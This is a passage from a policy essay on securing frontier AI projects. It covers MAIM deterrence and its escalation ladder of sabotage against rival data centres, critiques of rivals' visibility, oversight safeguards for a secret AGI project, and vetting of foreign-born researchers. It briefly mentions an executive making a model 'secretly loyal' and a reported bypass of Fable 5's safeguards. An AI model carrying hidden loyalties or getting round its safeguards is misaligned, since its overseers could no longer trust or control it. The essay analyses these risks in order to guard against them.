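In March 2025 Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that no major power can accept a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeded and would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and because every state would know this, none would try.

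They set out five steps a state might take to escalate. The last column of the table describes how super-security would affect each one.

| Step | Examples | Effect of super-security |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | Blocks much of it |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, secretly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | Makes it much harder |
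| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, hacking data centres or their power stations | Protects isolated networks, but not power stations outside them |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power stations | Little protection |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | None |

Super-security would therefore obstruct the mildest ways of disrupting a rival's AI project while leaving the most violent ones available. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. In a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing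 their best models.

For this reason Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings that states will not fortify their largest AI projects. They cite as a precedent the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, so that neither would expect to survive a nuclear war it had started. They also doubt fortification would work. Underground data centres could take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

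Hendrycks and colleagues call information security against superpowers "implausible". They say it could take years of extreme effort, cause American companies to lose many of their Chinese researchers, and force the remaining staff to move somewhere isolated. The later SL5 draft allows secure offices in cities and doesn't exclude foreign staff, which weakens part of this argument, but nobody has shown that the complete design works.

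#### Can rivals see enough?

MAIM requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this is much harder than MAIM's inventors admit. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for a rival to react, or happen at any of a dozen or more laboratories spread across many sites. The spying each side needs for reassurance also helps it steal the other's technology.

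A false alarm or a missed warning could be disastrous. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and attacks. In his example of a missed warning, American spies overlook a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a circular problem in the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues. They expect the threat of sabotage to help states win inspection rights, but a state needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI, a research institute that worries about losing control of AI, also doubts that sabotage would cause more than delay, citing an estimate that Stuxnet affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI would set earlier limits, on advanced chip factories or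 large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see more easily. That would mean stopping the development of advanced AI altogether and delaying some of its benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They say most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, long enough for a rival to respond. They also argue that vague limits can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

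In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford, another critic, doubts that MAIM can work as nuclear deterrence has, partly because a victim may not know who sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can disable a dangerous project, or at least make it slower and more expensive, even if nobody learns who was responsible, so it does not need to be a punishment.

These replies make a reasonable case that MAIM would be better than an unmanaged race, but they do not show that either side could see enough of the other's AI work. The power-grid example is weak evidence because rivals have many other reasons not to attack the grid. Estimates of how much time either side would have to respond also depend on forecasts about a kind of AI that does not yet exist.

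The argument against super-security is also weaker because rivals are already hard to observe. If spies struggle to judge another country's progress, leaving developers exposed may do little to prevent a false alarm. Hiding even more could still make a false alarm more likely. A country could reduce that danger by protecting its model weights and insights while letting others verify where its chips are and broadly what they are used for.

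Researchers at RAND have proposed ways to make rivals less afraid without leaving AI projects open to sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend making the AI industry more resilient, to deter conflict and avoid disrupting American progress. Spare data centres and backup copies would help, but they would also give thieves more targets.

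Whether super-security is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk of theft and increases the risk of war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it cut the chance of theft from 60 to 10 per cent but raised the chance of a physical attack from 1 to 5 per cent. It would reduce the expected harm only if an attack were less than 12.5 times as harmful as a theft (50 ÷ 4). A limited strike on an empty building might meet that condition, but a war between nuclear powers almost certainly would not.

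The debate about how China would react is largely Western. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do, while MIRI calls for more work on differences in strategic culture and tolerance of risk. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Early that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Neither the speech nor the travel advice shows whether China would attack a foreign data centre.

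### Who would watch a secret project?

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice that a developer is taking dangerous risks or misusing its models. Compartmentalisation has a similar effect inside the company, because an employee who sees only one part of a project may not recognise a problem with the whole. Super-security could also concentrate power. If only a few companies or one government could afford to build the most capable models, and nobody else had a copy, their leaders might gain great economic and military power with little to check it.

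Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of developing AGI. She does not say whether it should, but proposes seven safeguards based partly on interviews with experts:

- Technical staff must report dangerous abilities, and have protected ways to raise objections.
- Work stops when risks pass agreed limits, and both staff and leaders can call an emergency pause.
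- A board of technical experts has legal power from Congress to block important decisions, such as training a new model.
- Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division tracks rivals and prepares for crises, including stolen weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- Another group develops ways to verify international agreements.
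- The board limits the authority of AI systems that carry out research.

The board would offer the strongest protection because it could stop a project rather than only advise its leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants objections to lead to a decision, with a representative speaking for anyone who wishes to remain anonymous. These measures would help staff who saw a technical danger. They would be less effective against a president who wanted to misuse the project, because most of the people doing the checking, apart from the board, would work for the project. They would be weaker still if he could replace the board's members.

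Secret oversight has failed before. From 2006 a secret American court repeatedly approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which congressional committees also oversaw. The programme faced no open challenge until a leak revealed it to the public in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

Super-security can also limit what insiders do. Under the SL5 draft's two-person rule, an executive who wanted to make a model secretly loyal to him would need more than one accomplice, whereas at a company with weak controls one trusted engineer might be enough. The rule protects the public only if the people who approve the work can refuse their employer.

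A developer can also keep its weights secret while publishing the results of safety tests and letting outside experts prompt a model at a secure site. Outsiders would still have to trust that they were testing the right model, and experts who study a model's internal workings would need deeper access. But public scrutiny is much easier to reconcile with secret weights than with secret research methods, which may include the methods used to make a model safe.

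Concentration worries other countries as well. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide without warning. The French president said European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where fear of losing access to the American GPS led Europe to build Galileo.

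If developers kept their strongest models inside closed networks, excluded countries would have a reason to build their own. Few could afford to match the leaders, but more projects would make the technology harder to control. Giving allies secure access might reduce their incentive to build their own models, but the additional sites or connections would increase the risk of theft.

### What happens to foreign-born researchers?

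American AI development depends heavily on people from abroad. Just Security cites a finding that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A rule against Chinese-born staff could therefore deprive American developers of a large share of their most capable people.

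The June 2026 export order was close to such a rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly identify its users' nationalities, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later, a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, but not Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

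Anthropic believed the order was a response to a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether vetting prevents espionage, but it strongly suggests that a sudden nationality rule can interrupt a developer's work. Just Security says the government could still take similar action against another model or company.

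The China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in November 2018 to counter economic espionage, provides a longer record of what can go wrong. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review found that only about a quarter of the initiative's 77 known cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. Several cases against academics collapsed, mostly ones over undisclosed links to China. The department ended the programme in February 2022, acknowledging a harmful perception that it treated people with ties to China differently.

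Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They reported that 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had considered leaving the country, though scientists who were already worried may have been more likely to answer. They also found that departures rose after 2018, but the pandemic and better opportunities in China may explain some of them. The evidence strongly suggests that the programme frightened researchers, but it is less clear how many left because of it.

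Security measures that drive out even one expert can greatly help a rival country. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the United States revoked his security clearance because it suspected him of being a communist, and in 1955 it let him leave for China, where he led the development of the country's missiles.

China now competes openly for such people. Just Security describes recruitment programmes aimed at leading foreign researchers, and President Xi Jinping has set a goal of gaining an advantage in the competition for talent by 2035. The Quincy Institute (2026), an American think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, calls excluding people by nationality "strategic self-harm" and recommends targeted safeguards for clearly defined sensitive fields. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that a researcher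 denied government funding over foreign affiliations still has the idea and now has a reason to seek support elsewhere.

Nationality is also a poor way to identify spies. Of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos named earlier, three (Hall, Greenglass and Seborer) were native-born Americans. If one in 1,000 Chinese-born researchers would help a foreign service (an invented figure), excluding all of them would remove 999 loyal people for each disloyal one. The foreign service could then try to recruit an American.

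But foreign ties can create risks, especially if a government can threaten an employee's family. Just Security therefore recommends more thorough checks for people with more dangerous access. Most staff would only have their legal status checked and their names compared with official watch lists. Employees who test unreleased models for weapons-related abilities would also be asked about travel, foreign contacts and business ties. The few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards would be investigated most thoroughly and checked continuously.

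This system would place the greatest burden on only a small group, but it would not treat every nationality alike. Employers need a separate licence for each Chinese national who works with certain controlled technology, and the government's policy is to deny licences for military technical data. A developer may therefore have to keep some Chinese researchers away from particular weapons tests, even if it has no reason to distrust them.
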